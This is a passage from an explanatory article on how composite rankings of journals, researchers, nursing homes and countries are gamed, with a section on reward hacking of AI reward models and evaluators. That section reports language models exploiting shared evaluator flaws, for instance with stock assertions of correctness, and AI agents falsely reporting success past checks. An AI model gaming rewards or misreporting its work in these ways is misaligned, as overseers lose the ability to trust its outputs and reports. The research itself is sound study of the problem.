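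This protection disappears if one action moves every metric. An action that lifts all of them by d lifts the score by d whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1.

Journal E, the last of the five invented journals, can try both approaches. Its impact factor is 2, and it passes D on the mean z-score once its impact factor exceeds 3. If E published 58 citable items in the two years that count, this takes 59 extra citations. Another 521 would raise its impact factor to 12, twice that of A, but E would still be fourth overall despite being first on the impact factor. No impact factor would get E past C, because a z-score on a list of five cannot exceed 2. That limits E's mean to −0.04, and C would still have 0.07.

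Now suppose E buys citations more widely, to papers of different ages and from journals in both databases. Its impact factor rises to 5.5, its SNIP to 1.5 and its h-index to 55. E comes second overall without ranking first on any metric.

| Journal | Mean z-score before | E's impact factor raised to 12 | All three of E's metrics raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
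| C | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| D | −0.94 | −1.02 | −1.64 |
| E | −1.18 | −0.07 | 0.73 |

### Moving one indicator and moving all of them

A gamer's gain can be compared across composites by measuring it in standard deviations of the composite score. The average of k standardised indicators that all correlate at r has a standard deviation of √([1 + (k − 1)r] / k), which is also its correlation with each indicator. For five indicators correlated at 0.8, this is 0.92. Moving one indicator by d standard deviations adds d/5 to the average, or 0.22d of the composite's standard deviations. Moving all five adds d, or 1.09d of the composite's standard deviations, because averaging cancels some of the honest differences between journals but does not reduce a shift shared by all the indicators. A composite is therefore slightly easier to move than a single indicator when manipulation affects all of them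 equally.

| Indicators moved by d | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.45d | 0.26d | 0.22d |
| Two of five | 0.89d | 0.52d | 0.44d |
| Four of five | 1.79d | 1.03d | 0.87d |
| All five | 2.24d | 1.29d | 1.09d |

Mingers and Yang's business data include 426 journals with an impact factor. On a list of that size, if scores are normally distributed, a journal in the middle would gain about 203 places on a single metric by raising its score two standard deviations. Raising one of five metrics by the same amount would gain it about 72 places on the composite. If the editor found an action that raised all five by that amount, the journal would gain about 207 places on the composite.

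The number of separate actions a gamer needs matters more than the number of indicators, because near-duplicates tend to move together. If a composite consists of the impact factor, CiteScore, SNIP, SJR and Eigenfactor, extra self-citations can move all of them except Eigenfactor. The relevant row of the table is then four of five, and the composite moves almost as far as a single metric would. This offsets the apparent advantage of redundant indicators in the table, where a given change has less effect when r is high.

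### Capturing an average through one indicator

Dividing by five gives little protection if one z-score can be enormous, and on a long list the limit of √(n − 1) is high. The limit arises because the z-scores on any metric add up to 0 and their squares add up to n, the number of journals. If one journal has a z-score of z, the others add up to −z, and the squares of n − 1 numbers with that total add up to at least z²/(n − 1). Therefore

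z² + z²/(n − 1) ≤ n, which gives z ≤ √(n − 1)

For 100 journals, the limit is 9.95. Suppose a composite averages five metrics that correlate at 0.8, and one journal is exactly average on all of them. If it pushes one metric towards the limit, its composite score approaches 1.99. The other 99 journals are then almost level on that metric, and their composite scores have a standard deviation of about 0.74. On average, fewer than one of them would still score higher.

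Nobody can reach the limit, but a value 20 standard deviations above the other journals' mean would leave only one or two journals ahead. If the other journals' impact factors have a standard deviation of 2, this means raising the impact factor by 40 points. A journal with 58 citable items would need about 2,300 extra citations to do this, while one with 1,000 items would need 40,000. Any metric that divides by the number of papers is much easier to manipulate for a small journal.

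Several rules limit how much one metric can contribute. The next table shows how many places the average journal would typically gain by pushing a single metric as far as it will go, and how much each rule reduces accuracy when nobody is cheating. The calculations assume normally distributed metrics.

| Rule | Places gained from one metric | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean z-score, no cap | About 49, to first place | None |
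| Mean z-score, capped at 2 | About 17 | A capped metric correlates at 0.995 with the original |
| Mean rank | About 12 | A ranked metric correlates at 0.98 with the original |
| Median z-score | About 9, or none if the metric was already above the journal's median | Error variance 43% higher if errors are independent, 2% higher if they correlate at 0.8 |
| Minimum z-score | About 12 if the metric was the journal's lowest, otherwise none | Error variance 124% higher if errors are independent, 6% higher if they correlate at 0.8 |

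Caps and ranks are easy ways to protect a composite. A cap should be based on an earlier year's mean and standard deviation, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to detect it.

Using the median or the minimum sacrifices less accuracy when the indicators' errors overlap heavily, because all the readings are then wrong in much the same way and it makes little difference which one the rule picks. This makes the median a reasonable choice for citation metrics, although an editor who can move three of the five metrics controls it completely.

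The minimum does well against single-indicator manipulation but can do badly against common manipulation. Under each rule, journal E would finish as follows.

| Rule | Before | Impact factor raised to 12 | All three metrics raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean z-score | 5th | 4th | 2nd |
| Mean rank | 5th | 4th | 2nd |
| Median z-score | 5th | 4th | 2nd |
| Minimum z-score | Tied last with D | Tied last with D | 1st |

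After the wider campaign, E is second on every metric, while A is only third on SNIP. The minimum therefore puts E first, only because E manipulated its metrics evenly. The minimum also makes sabotage easy wherever outsiders can lower a score, since a restaurant's rival, for example, would need to post bad reviews on only one website.

### Effort that shifts towards what is measured

So far, the calculation has assumed that the gamer pays for manipulation with money. Many editors instead use time they would otherwise spend on something useful, and losing that work can do more harm than the distortion of the ranking.

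Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder for the worker to put effort into another, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

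In the simplest case, an editor has ten hours a week to divide between seeking citations and checking the statistics in manuscripts, and finds the two equally tiring. If the editor's reward depends only on citations, even a small reward will lead the editor to spend all ten hours seeking them, and the journal will get worse even if nobody fakes anything.

Adding an indicator of statistical errors to the composite might move some of those hours back, even if it correlates poorly with the other indicators and barely changes the ranking, whereas a sixth citation metric would not. Analysts who select indicators by correlation are likely to reject it, so a builder who expects people to respond to the score needs to consider what behavior each indicator encourages. The other remedy is to attach less money or prestige to the score, which is usually up to the universities and funders that use it.

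### Checks that each have to be passed

Averaging indicators dilutes manipulation but does not detect it. The builder can also use the indicators as separate checks and reject any claim that fails one of them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) analyses this arrangement for AI agents that report on their own work and receive rewards for success.

Suppose check k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, the checks work independently, and a claim that fails any check earns nothing or worse. The probability that a false claim gets through is then

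(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

With five checks that each catch half of all false claims, about 3 per cent get through. A limited budget is best spent on the checks with the largest −log(1 − s) per pound, where s is the share of false claims a check catches. On this logarithmic scale, one check that catches 90 per cent is worth slightly more than three that each catch 50 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. If all five always fail together, they are no better than one, and 50 per cent of false claims get through. Suppose instead that all five miss the same tenth of false claims and are independent on the rest, with each still catching half overall. About 12 per cent of false claims then get through, nearly four times as many as with full independence, and adding more checks could never bring the figure below 10 per cent.

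Su's proof shows that the product limits the chance that a given false claim escapes detection. Su presents it as a limit on the gaming rate, which is a different quantity, defined as the fraction of claimed successes that are false. If 80 of every 100 claims are false and 3 per cent of those get through, about 11 per cent of the accepted claims are false. The gaming rate therefore depends on the number of gaming attempts as well as the quality of the checks. In Su's simulation, a full system of audits, rewards and resource allocation reduced the gaming rate from 0.333 to 0.115, but Su accepts that a simulation cannot establish how large the effect would be in live use.

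None of this applies to an average. If four metrics rise and Eigenfactor doesn't, the average still rises four-fifths as much as if all five had risen. To benefit from Su's result, a builder would have to treat a gap between metrics as grounds for investigation. Two metrics that correlate at 0.8 typically differ by about 0.63 standard deviations for the same journal. If an average journal moves one of them by two standard deviations, the gap is more than three times the usual size. If it moves both by two, the gap doesn't change and this check misses the manipulation.

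### Attacks on ensembles of reward models

Researchers who train AI models can come close to observing true quality while a metric is being gamed, which nobody can do for a journal. They use a reward model, a neural network trained on examples of which answers people prefer, to score a language model's answers. Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, and in doing so they can exploit flaws in the reward model, much as an editor might exploit flaws in a journal's metrics. If the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation.

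Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised single imperfect rewards in small simulated environments where they knew the true reward. This pattern occurred in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether combining five reward models would reduce overoptimization. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller models on those labels, each from a different random seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean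 minus a penalty for the variance between the scores.

They attacked each combination with two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score; they used n up to 12,500. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself; they ran it for 3,000 steps. With best-of-n, answers chosen by an ensemble scored about 30 per cent higher on the large model than those chosen by a single reward model, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation under best-of-n, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy, probably because one badly mistaken member can pull up the average.

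Overoptimisation was harder to prevent under reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When the language model trained against the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. This suggests the optimiser was finding answers that only some of the models overrated, which is equivalent to manipulating a single indicator.

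Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using more varied ensembles and, for two of their three tasks, real human preferences. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each version into five reward models, also with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from the start of training with ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage.

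The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. The largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on the summarising task, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two models with different starting seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half of the time. Agreement between them also fell during reinforcement learning, so correlations measured before an attack were a poor guide to those during it.

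The researchers then used best-of-n with the largest reward models to choose summaries, and used an even larger reward model to compare each choice with an unselected summary. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 per cent for the less varied ensemble and 90 per cent for the more varied one. Differences between combining rules were small. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although it did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summarising task.

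But all five reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to some of the same bad habits, so averaging the scores gave no protection against them. About 8 per cent of answers in the human preference data for an assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the assistant's answers were lists. On a second task, summaries doubled in length. On a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

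The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues used a reward model to define quality, so any preference it shared with the five smaller models counted as quality. Their experiment was therefore good at detecting flaws that differed among the five, which are the kind an ensemble can correct. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the final answers with human data, so they could also detect flaws that the models shared.

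### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work generally supports the view that ensembles reduce only the errors that differ between members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast an average of reward models converges when they are drawn from a common distribution, such as repeated training runs. An error that the training method produces in every run would remain in the average.

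*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies training that repeats in rounds, with new preference data and a new reward model each time. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one. Larger reward models gained more from averaging and from the minimum rule, but the larger of the two sizes tested had only 160 million parameters, so it is hard to know how far that trend continues.

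Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how the danger grows with the amount of searching. Suppose a gamer tries K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the average has error variance v, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

in expectation, once any constant offset is removed. The limit grows slowly, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases it by only 41 per cent. It also provides a way to price an ensemble in terms of searching. Five judges with independent errors have a v one-fifth that of a single judge. To reach the same limit against them as 100 candidates reach against one judge, the gamer would need 100⁵ candidates, or ten billion. If the five judges' errors correlate at 0.8, v falls only to 0.84 of its former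 value, and 240 candidates are enough. Citation errors probably have heavier tails than this, so these numbers shouldn't be applied directly to journals.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, just as a correlation matrix of journal metrics cannot. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that averaging would reduce anyway. Outside evidence of quality can reveal the rest, but when the builder subtracts a noisy quality measure from each judge's score, the same noise enters every result and looks exactly like shared error. A builder who can find two outside measures with unrelated errors can solve this problem.

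In the practical test, five judges chose among a language model's answers to 120 school mathematics questions, with up to 32 answers per question. The model got only 3 per cent of its attempts right. Compared with using single judges, averaging all five judges' scores reduced the exaggeration in the winning score by 0.107 and raised the proportion of correct choices by 0.028. Both intervals excluded zero, the second only just. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement or either of two ways of weighting the judges led to correct choices about as often as using the plain mean, but the test was too small to detect modest differences.

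Shared errors can spread even when no optimiser deliberately exploits them. In Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, language models learned to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", with other AI models judging the answers. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about such capitals in training. The two language models trained on that vote then refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they had previously known.

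Those twelve answers came from 750 training questions. In a separate experiment with more lenient verdicts, changing only those twelve from accepted to rejected raised one model's refusals from 5 to 90 per cent. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate, the figures a developer would normally watch, didn't reveal the problem.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed something closer to deliberate gaming. They trained a language model on school mathematics, using as its reward the probability that an evaluator model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy first rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned to write stock phrases asserting that its answer must be right, and to state the answer repeatedly.

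The researchers then averaged the logarithms of the probabilities from four evaluators from different developers, one of them the model in training. This is effectively a geometric mean, which is stricter than a plain average. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the same stock reasoning worked on most of the evaluators.

Giving the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the questions worked much better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had 10 per cent of the answers and declined slightly when it had only 1 per cent. School mathematics is unusually well suited to this remedy because every question has a known answer.

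## How composites have fared under manipulation

The best evidence on whether composites resist gaming comes from scores that affected people's money or careers. Most of the evidence on journals concerns single metrics, but knowing which metrics each gaming method affects shows how a composite would have changed. Composite rankings of researchers, nursing homes and countries have also had real consequences.

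### Shrinking the count of citable items

A journal's impact factor rises if the company that calculates it stops counting some of the journal's items as articles or reviews, because citations to those items still count. *Deep impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) describes what happened to *Current Biology* after Cell Press bought it. The journal's 2002 impact factor of 7.0 was based on 1,032 citable items, and its 2003 figure of 11.9 on only 634. Papers from 2001 count towards both figures, but the first calculation included 528 of them and the second only 300. Citations rose by about 4 per cent, so the smaller count explains most of the increase in the impact factor. The change may have been justified, since news items don't belong in the count, in which case the earlier figure was misleading.

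Clarivate now classifies each section of a journal by features such as abstracts, authors' addresses, length and cited references. Publishers can ask the company to reclassify items until 1 August, the deadline for corrections to its one update of the year.

A journal can also gain by putting papers online long before assigning them to an issue, which gives them more time to collect citations before the two-year window opens. Since 2022, Clarivate has dated papers by their first appearance online if that year differs from the issue's. This removes much of the benefit of delay for the papers it covers, which are those indexed with an online date of 2020 or later.

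### Self-citation

Clarivate withheld the impact factors of 20 journals in 2025, 16 of them for self-citation. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* gives the share of citations in each impact factor that came from the journal itself. The shares ranged from 49 to 92 per cent, with a median of 63. A share of 49 per cent roughly doubles a journal's impact factor compared with what it would be without self-citations, and a share of 92 per cent multiplies it by 12.5.

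The effect on rank is harder to predict. Clarivate ranks the journals with and without self-citations and reports the percentage shift. *Media Education* had a self-citation share of 92 per cent and shifted by 35 per cent in its category. The *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* had a share of only 64 per cent but the largest shift, at 43 per cent. *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures* belongs to four categories, and the same self-citations shifted its rank by 13 per cent in one and 29 per cent in another. The gain depends on how close the other journals' scores are to each other, and the same is true of a composite.

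A high share doesn't prove that an editor pressed authors for citations, because in a narrow or regional field one journal may have published most of the relevant papers. The list is therefore good evidence of distorted metrics but weaker evidence of gaming. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024): "We do not presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing."

### Citations exchanged between journals

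*Brazilian citation scheme outed* (Van Noorden, 2013) reported that several Brazilian medical journals had published articles full of references to one another's recent papers. Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, who had edited one of the journals, admitted that editors had agreed to do this because the government agency that graded graduate programmes gave so much weight to impact factors.

The 2025 suppressions for citation stacking involve two pairs of journals, and the evidence about intent is less clear. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17 per cent of the citations counted in the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31 per cent of those counted for the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. In both pairs, more than 80 per cent of the citations from one journal to the other were to papers from the two years that count towards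 the impact factor.

Sami Sajjadifar, whose company publishes *Chemical Methodologies*, told Retraction Watch that the decision was "very wrong and dangerous" and attributed the citations to overlap between the journals' subjects. He also described the 17 per cent as the share of *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*'s citations that went to his journal. In Clarivate's table, it is the share of his journal's impact factor that came from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, which is more serious. Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said an internal investigation had found no integrity problems, and it appealed.

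An editor who aims only at the impact factor will usually raise other metrics too, because CiteScore, SNIP, SJR, Eigenfactor and h5 also use citations to papers from the previous two years. If a journal publishes 29 papers a year and obtains 59 extra citations to its papers from those two years, its impact factor rises by 1.02. Its CiteScore rises by 0.51, because CiteScore divides by four years of papers, and the citations per paper used in SNIP rise by 0.68.

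### Bought citations

Citations can also be bought. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, created a profile for a fictional researcher and paid a seller $300 for 50 citations, or $6 each. At that price, the 59 citations that the invented journal E needed to pass D would cost $354. Citations from journals in Web of Science or Scopus may well cost more, since the seller has to get papers past those journals' editors.

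If the citing papers appear in places that only Google Scholar covers, h5 is the only one of the seven metrics that can rise. If they appear in journals that all three databases cover, bought citations have the same effect as exchanged ones. The table assumes that the extra citations are to papers from the previous two years.

| Metric | Fewer citable items | Self-citation | Exchanged or widely indexed bought citations |
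|---|---|---|---|
| Journal Impact Factor | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Immediacy Index | Rises | No change | No change |
| Eigenfactor | No change | No change | Rises |
| CiteScore | No change | Rises | Rises |
| SNIP | No change | Rises | Rises |
| SJR | No change | Rises up to a cap | Rises more if the citing journal is prestigious |
| h5 | No change | May rise | May rise |

Reducing the count of citable items affects little more than one indicator. CiteScore, SNIP and SJR use Scopus's own classification of papers, while Eigenfactor and h5 don't divide by the number of papers at all. Averaging all seven indicators would therefore considerably dilute the effect of this method. It would protect much less against exchanged or bought citations, which are common forms of manipulation. Even in Bradshaw and Brook's composite, which uses five metrics from three databases, the Immediacy Index is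 the only metric certain not to change.

### The Addleton philosophy journals

A case from philosophy comes close to a direct test of a journal composite. In *How a widely used ranking system ended up with three fake journals*, Żuradzki (2024) reports that journals from Addleton Academic Publishers ranked 3rd, 5th and 6th on the 2023 CiteScore list of 806 philosophy journals. He and Leszek Wroński found this after their faculty at Jagiellonian University in Kraków began to evaluate staff with a ranking based on Scopus.

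Addleton's journals cited each other heavily. The CiteScore of *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, which came 3rd, was based on 541 citations, 208 of them from Addleton journals. Without those, the score would have been 38 per cent lower. The other citations came mostly from journals published by Frontiers and MDPI.

All three journals were also in the top 100 on SJR. If that list had the same 806 journals, 100th place would be at about the 88th percentile, while 3rd place on CiteScore is near the 100th percentile. SJR may therefore have been somewhat less affected by the manipulation, probably because it gives less weight to citations from journals with little prestige. But the fake journals still ranked above hundreds of real ones on SJR.

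Żuradzki doesn't give SNIP values, so the test is incomplete. The journals' SNIP scores may have been lower, since SNIP corrects for long reference lists, and papers in Frontiers and MDPI journals probably cite more recent work than most philosophy papers do. If a composite averaged percentiles on CiteScore, SJR and SNIP, a journal that came 3rd on CiteScore and 100th on SJR would average above 75 unless its SNIP was below the 38th percentile. A composite would probably have moved these journals out of the top ten but still given them respectable scores.

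A university in Kraków ranks journals by SJR and SNIP and uses fixed percentile cutoffs, so each fake journal above a cutoff pushes a legitimate one below it. When Żuradzki and Wroński alerted colleagues who had helped introduce the rankings, those colleagues were indifferent.

The two philosophers exposed the journals by looking at what was in them. The papers followed a template and were full of terms such as "blockchain" and "metaverse". In each paper, the authors claimed to have narrowed between 170 and 180 articles down to between 30 and 35. Some authors listed affiliations with institutes that appear not to exist, and the three journals shared an editorial board that included ten dead people. Citation metrics use none of this information, so adding more of them to a composite wouldn't have revealed it.

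Żuradzki quotes a philosophy article that combined existing rankings into four meta-rankings and found that CiteScore correlated most strongly with all of them. Its author tentatively took this as a reason to prefer CiteScore for journals with no other ranking. But three fake journals hardly affect a correlation across many journals, most of them honest, and a false CiteScore is hardest to notice when the journal is obscure and has no other ranking.

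### Clarivate's suppressions and rule changes

Clarivate's main response to distorted citations is to withhold a journal's impact factor for a year. The numbers have varied widely.

| Release | Impact factors withheld | Known reasons or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 14 for self-citation, 6 for stacking |
| 2020 | 33 | Self-citation, after a change in Clarivate's method |
| 2021 | 10 | |
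| 2022 | 3 | |
| 2023 | 4 | |
| 2024 | 17 | Clarivate had added 7,200 journals |
| 2025 | 20 | 16 for self-citation, 4 for stacking |
| 2026 | 8 | |

The 2018 figures come from The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), which reports that Clarivate also issued expressions of concern about five journals after finding anomalies too late for the main report. *Sesión D5*, a set of Clarivate training slides (Delgado, 2026), gives the 2026 count as eight out of 22,643 journals, or about one in 2,800.

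The fall from 20 to eight may mean that editors have become more careful, that manipulators have become better at hiding, or that fewer journals happened to exceed the threshold. Changes in method and coverage make it even harder to identify a trend. Since 2020, Clarivate has compared each journal with others in its subject category and examined the citations it gives as well as those it receives. To detect citation stacking, it checks how much of a journal's impact factor comes from a single donor journal and how heavily that donor's citations are concentrated in the two years used to calculate the impact factor. Publishers can appeal only if they provide data.

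Comparing a journal with its category can also flag journals that have done nothing wrong. When Clarivate withheld the impact factors of three economic history journals, Phil Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that the decision revealed more about the company's methods than about manipulation. A small field has few journals, so researchers who publish in one can hardly avoid citing the others.

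Suppressing a journal's impact factor doesn't remove the distortion from a composite. The journal keeps its Journal Citation Indicator, which is the average citation impact of its papers over three years, adjusted for field, age and type of paper. That indicator counts citations from any indexed document, so the journal's citations to itself can still raise it. Elsevier may also continue to publish CiteScore, SNIP and SJR for the journal. If the composite averages whatever metrics are available, suppression may lower the journal's score very little. A better rule would be to treat suppression as a reason to investigate and to mark the composite as unreliable for that year.

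In the main rule change of 2025, Clarivate stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers in the impact factor, although retracted papers still count as citable items. In one of its illustrations, a journal has ten citable items and ten citations, two of which involve retracted papers. Its impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8. For a second journal, with 4,810 citations and 1,015 citable items, losing four citations makes no difference after rounding. The change affected 1 per cent of journals, according to Retraction Watch, and caused none of that year's suppressions.

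The rule can remove the benefit of fake papers only after they have been retracted. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told 张 (2026) in the interview *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励* that retracted items make up only 0.04 per cent of the database. Also in 2025, Clarivate stopped giving impact factors to journals it only partly indexes. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) names only one new feature, a "Forthcoming" label for journals whose metrics are delayed by missing content.

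Clarivate can also remove a journal from Web of Science. Its editors put journals on hold while they check them against 24 quality criteria, and Quaderi said that they remove 85 per cent of the journals they re-evaluate. They removed *Cureus*, which had been on hold over the quality of its articles. Retraction Watch reports that they lifted the hold on *Heliyon* after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions. This kind of check takes much more work than recalculating a citation metric, but editors who read a journal can find problems that correlations between metrics would not show.

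Moderate manipulation is probably much harder to detect. A journal that supplies 30 per cent of its own citations has an impact factor 43 per cent higher than it would be without them. That share is well below the lowest on the 2025 list, though the list doesn't include Clarivate's threshold. If four partner journals each supply 8 per cent of a journal's citations, together they raise its impact factor by 47 per cent, and each supplies less than half as much as *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* did.

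Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and found that reference lists had grown longer and self-citations more common. They interpret these trends as Goodhart's law at work. Some of the growth may come from honest authors having more papers to cite, so the trends don't show how much gaming goes undetected. If every journal's citations rose by the same proportion, z-scores and ranks wouldn't change, so a composite that uses them is affected only by inflation that differs between journals.

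### A composite score for researchers

The best-known composite for individual scientists comes from John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 in *Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines*. It uses Scopus data to combine six indicators:

- total citations
- the h-index
- a version of the h-index adjusted for the number of co-authors
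- citations to papers the researcher wrote alone
- citations to papers the researcher wrote alone or as first author
- citations to papers the researcher wrote alone, or as first or last author

Each indicator is converted to a scale from 0 to 1 by the formula

ln(1 + value) / ln(1 + highest value)

and the six results are added up. The published database includes the top 100,000 researchers overall and the top 2 per cent in each subfield. Many universities announce how many of their staff are on this "top 2 per cent" list, which gives researchers a reason to care about it.

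The logarithm limits how far one huge figure can raise the score, but four of the six indicators are nested counts of the same citations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 citations, of which 100 are to papers she wrote alone. Adding citations to her first-author papers brings the count to 400, and adding those to her last-author papers brings it to 700. Assume for simplicity that the highest value on each of the four counts is 100,000. If she gets 500 more citations to papers on which she was a middle author, her score rises by about 0.035. If those 500 are to papers she wrote alone, all four counts rise and her score goes up by 0.307, nearly nine times as much. The h-index and its adjusted version may rise too.

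The composite gives extra weight to sole and leading authorship because total citations favour people who add their names to many large collaborations. But this means the citations that count most are also the ones a researcher working alone can most easily arrange, by citing her own papers.

In 2019, Ioannidis and colleagues released a larger database that gave every score with and without self-citations, including citations by co-authors. *Hundreds of extreme self-citing scientists revealed in new database* (Van Noorden and Singh Chawla, 2019) found at least 250 researchers who had received more than half their citations from themselves or their co-authors. The median share was 12.7 per cent, and the share for one computer scientist in India was 94 per cent.

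This is evidence that the composite's inputs were inflated. It doesn't prove that anyone was targeting the composite, since most of those citations predate the public list and would also have raised an ordinary h-index. Comparing the two versions of the score revealed the inflation. Combining six indicators didn't reveal it, because self-citations can raise all six.

Removing self-citations doesn't remove exchanged or bought ones. To help detect these, the database includes the number of distinct papers that cite each researcher, which is suspiciously low if a few papers supply many citations. Alam's tool, which gives less credit for citations from colleagues and co-authors, also calculates a stricter score that ignores them, but both scores would fully count citations bought from strangers. A gap of more than 10 per cent between the two scores indicates heavy reliance on the researcher's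 own network, though Alam cautions that the gap doesn't measure quality and that neither score should be used for hiring.

Clarivate's separate list of highly cited researchers uses exclusion rather than a weighted score. Retraction Watch reports that the company has extended its checks for excessive self-citation, retractions and implausibly high output, which it previously did by hand for particular regions or disciplines.

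### Pakistan's journal ranking

Pakistan's Higher Education Commission used a composite for official decisions about journals. Under a 2019 policy, it ranked them by a weighted average of citation metrics and sorted them into categories. In 2024, it replaced this system with categories based on which databases list a journal.

A government may make this change because it wants a system that is simpler to explain or cheaper to run, so the change isn't evidence that anybody had gamed the average. But a manipulator who could gain a little from every extra citation under a weighted average would, when categories depend on database listing, mainly need to get the journal listed and avoid its removal. Whether that is harder depends on how well the databases check journals, and Scopus had listed nine Addleton journals before it removed four of them.

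### US nursing-home stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency behind the hospital ratings, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. Each home's overall rating combines ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality of care. State inspectors carry out the health inspections, but for years the homes themselves reported the data for the other two ratings.

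In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied nursing homes in California between 2009 and 2013. They found that homes with better ratings made more money, which gave owners a motive to inflate their ratings. They compared what the homes reported with what inspectors found, and concluded that genuine improvement couldn't explain all of the rise in self-reported ratings.

Later checks against other records support this. In 2018, the agency replaced the homes' own staffing figures with payroll data. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12 per cent. Not all of the difference was false reporting, because the old figures covered only the two weeks before an inspection and a home could truthfully report extra staff brought in for that fortnight. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared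 homes' reports with hospital claims and found that homes had reported only 57.5 per cent of residents' falls that led to major injuries.

The agency's rule for combining the ratings limited the damage. In the years that Han and colleagues studied, a home started with its inspection stars. It gained a star if its staffing rating was four or five and higher than its inspection rating, and another if its quality rating was five. It lost a star for the lowest rating on either staffing or quality. A home with one inspection star could gain at most one more.

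| Inspection stars | Overall stars with three stars for staffing and quality | Overall stars after both rise to five | Plain average after both rise to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |

False reports could still turn an average home into a five-star one, a serious failure for families choosing a home for a parent. But the cap held the worst homes to two stars, while a plain average would have given them 3.7. The agency's rule protected against inflated scores in these homes by starting with one independently collected indicator and limiting how much the others could add. For homes with three inspection stars, where the cap didn't apply, the rule rewarded inflated reports even more than an average would have.

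### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It scored each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes, and averaged the ten scores with equal weight. Governments wanted to rank higher because politicians and investors paid attention to the list.

The World Bank's Doing Business 2018 ranked China 78th. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, published in 2021, China would have ranked 85th if staff hadn't altered its data after pressure from senior officials. They changed figures for starting a business, access to credit and paying taxes, which raised China's overall score by less than one point. The overall score is an average of ten topic scores, so those three had to rise by less than ten points in total. This moved China up seven places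 because many economies in the middle of the ranking had almost identical scores. Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role.

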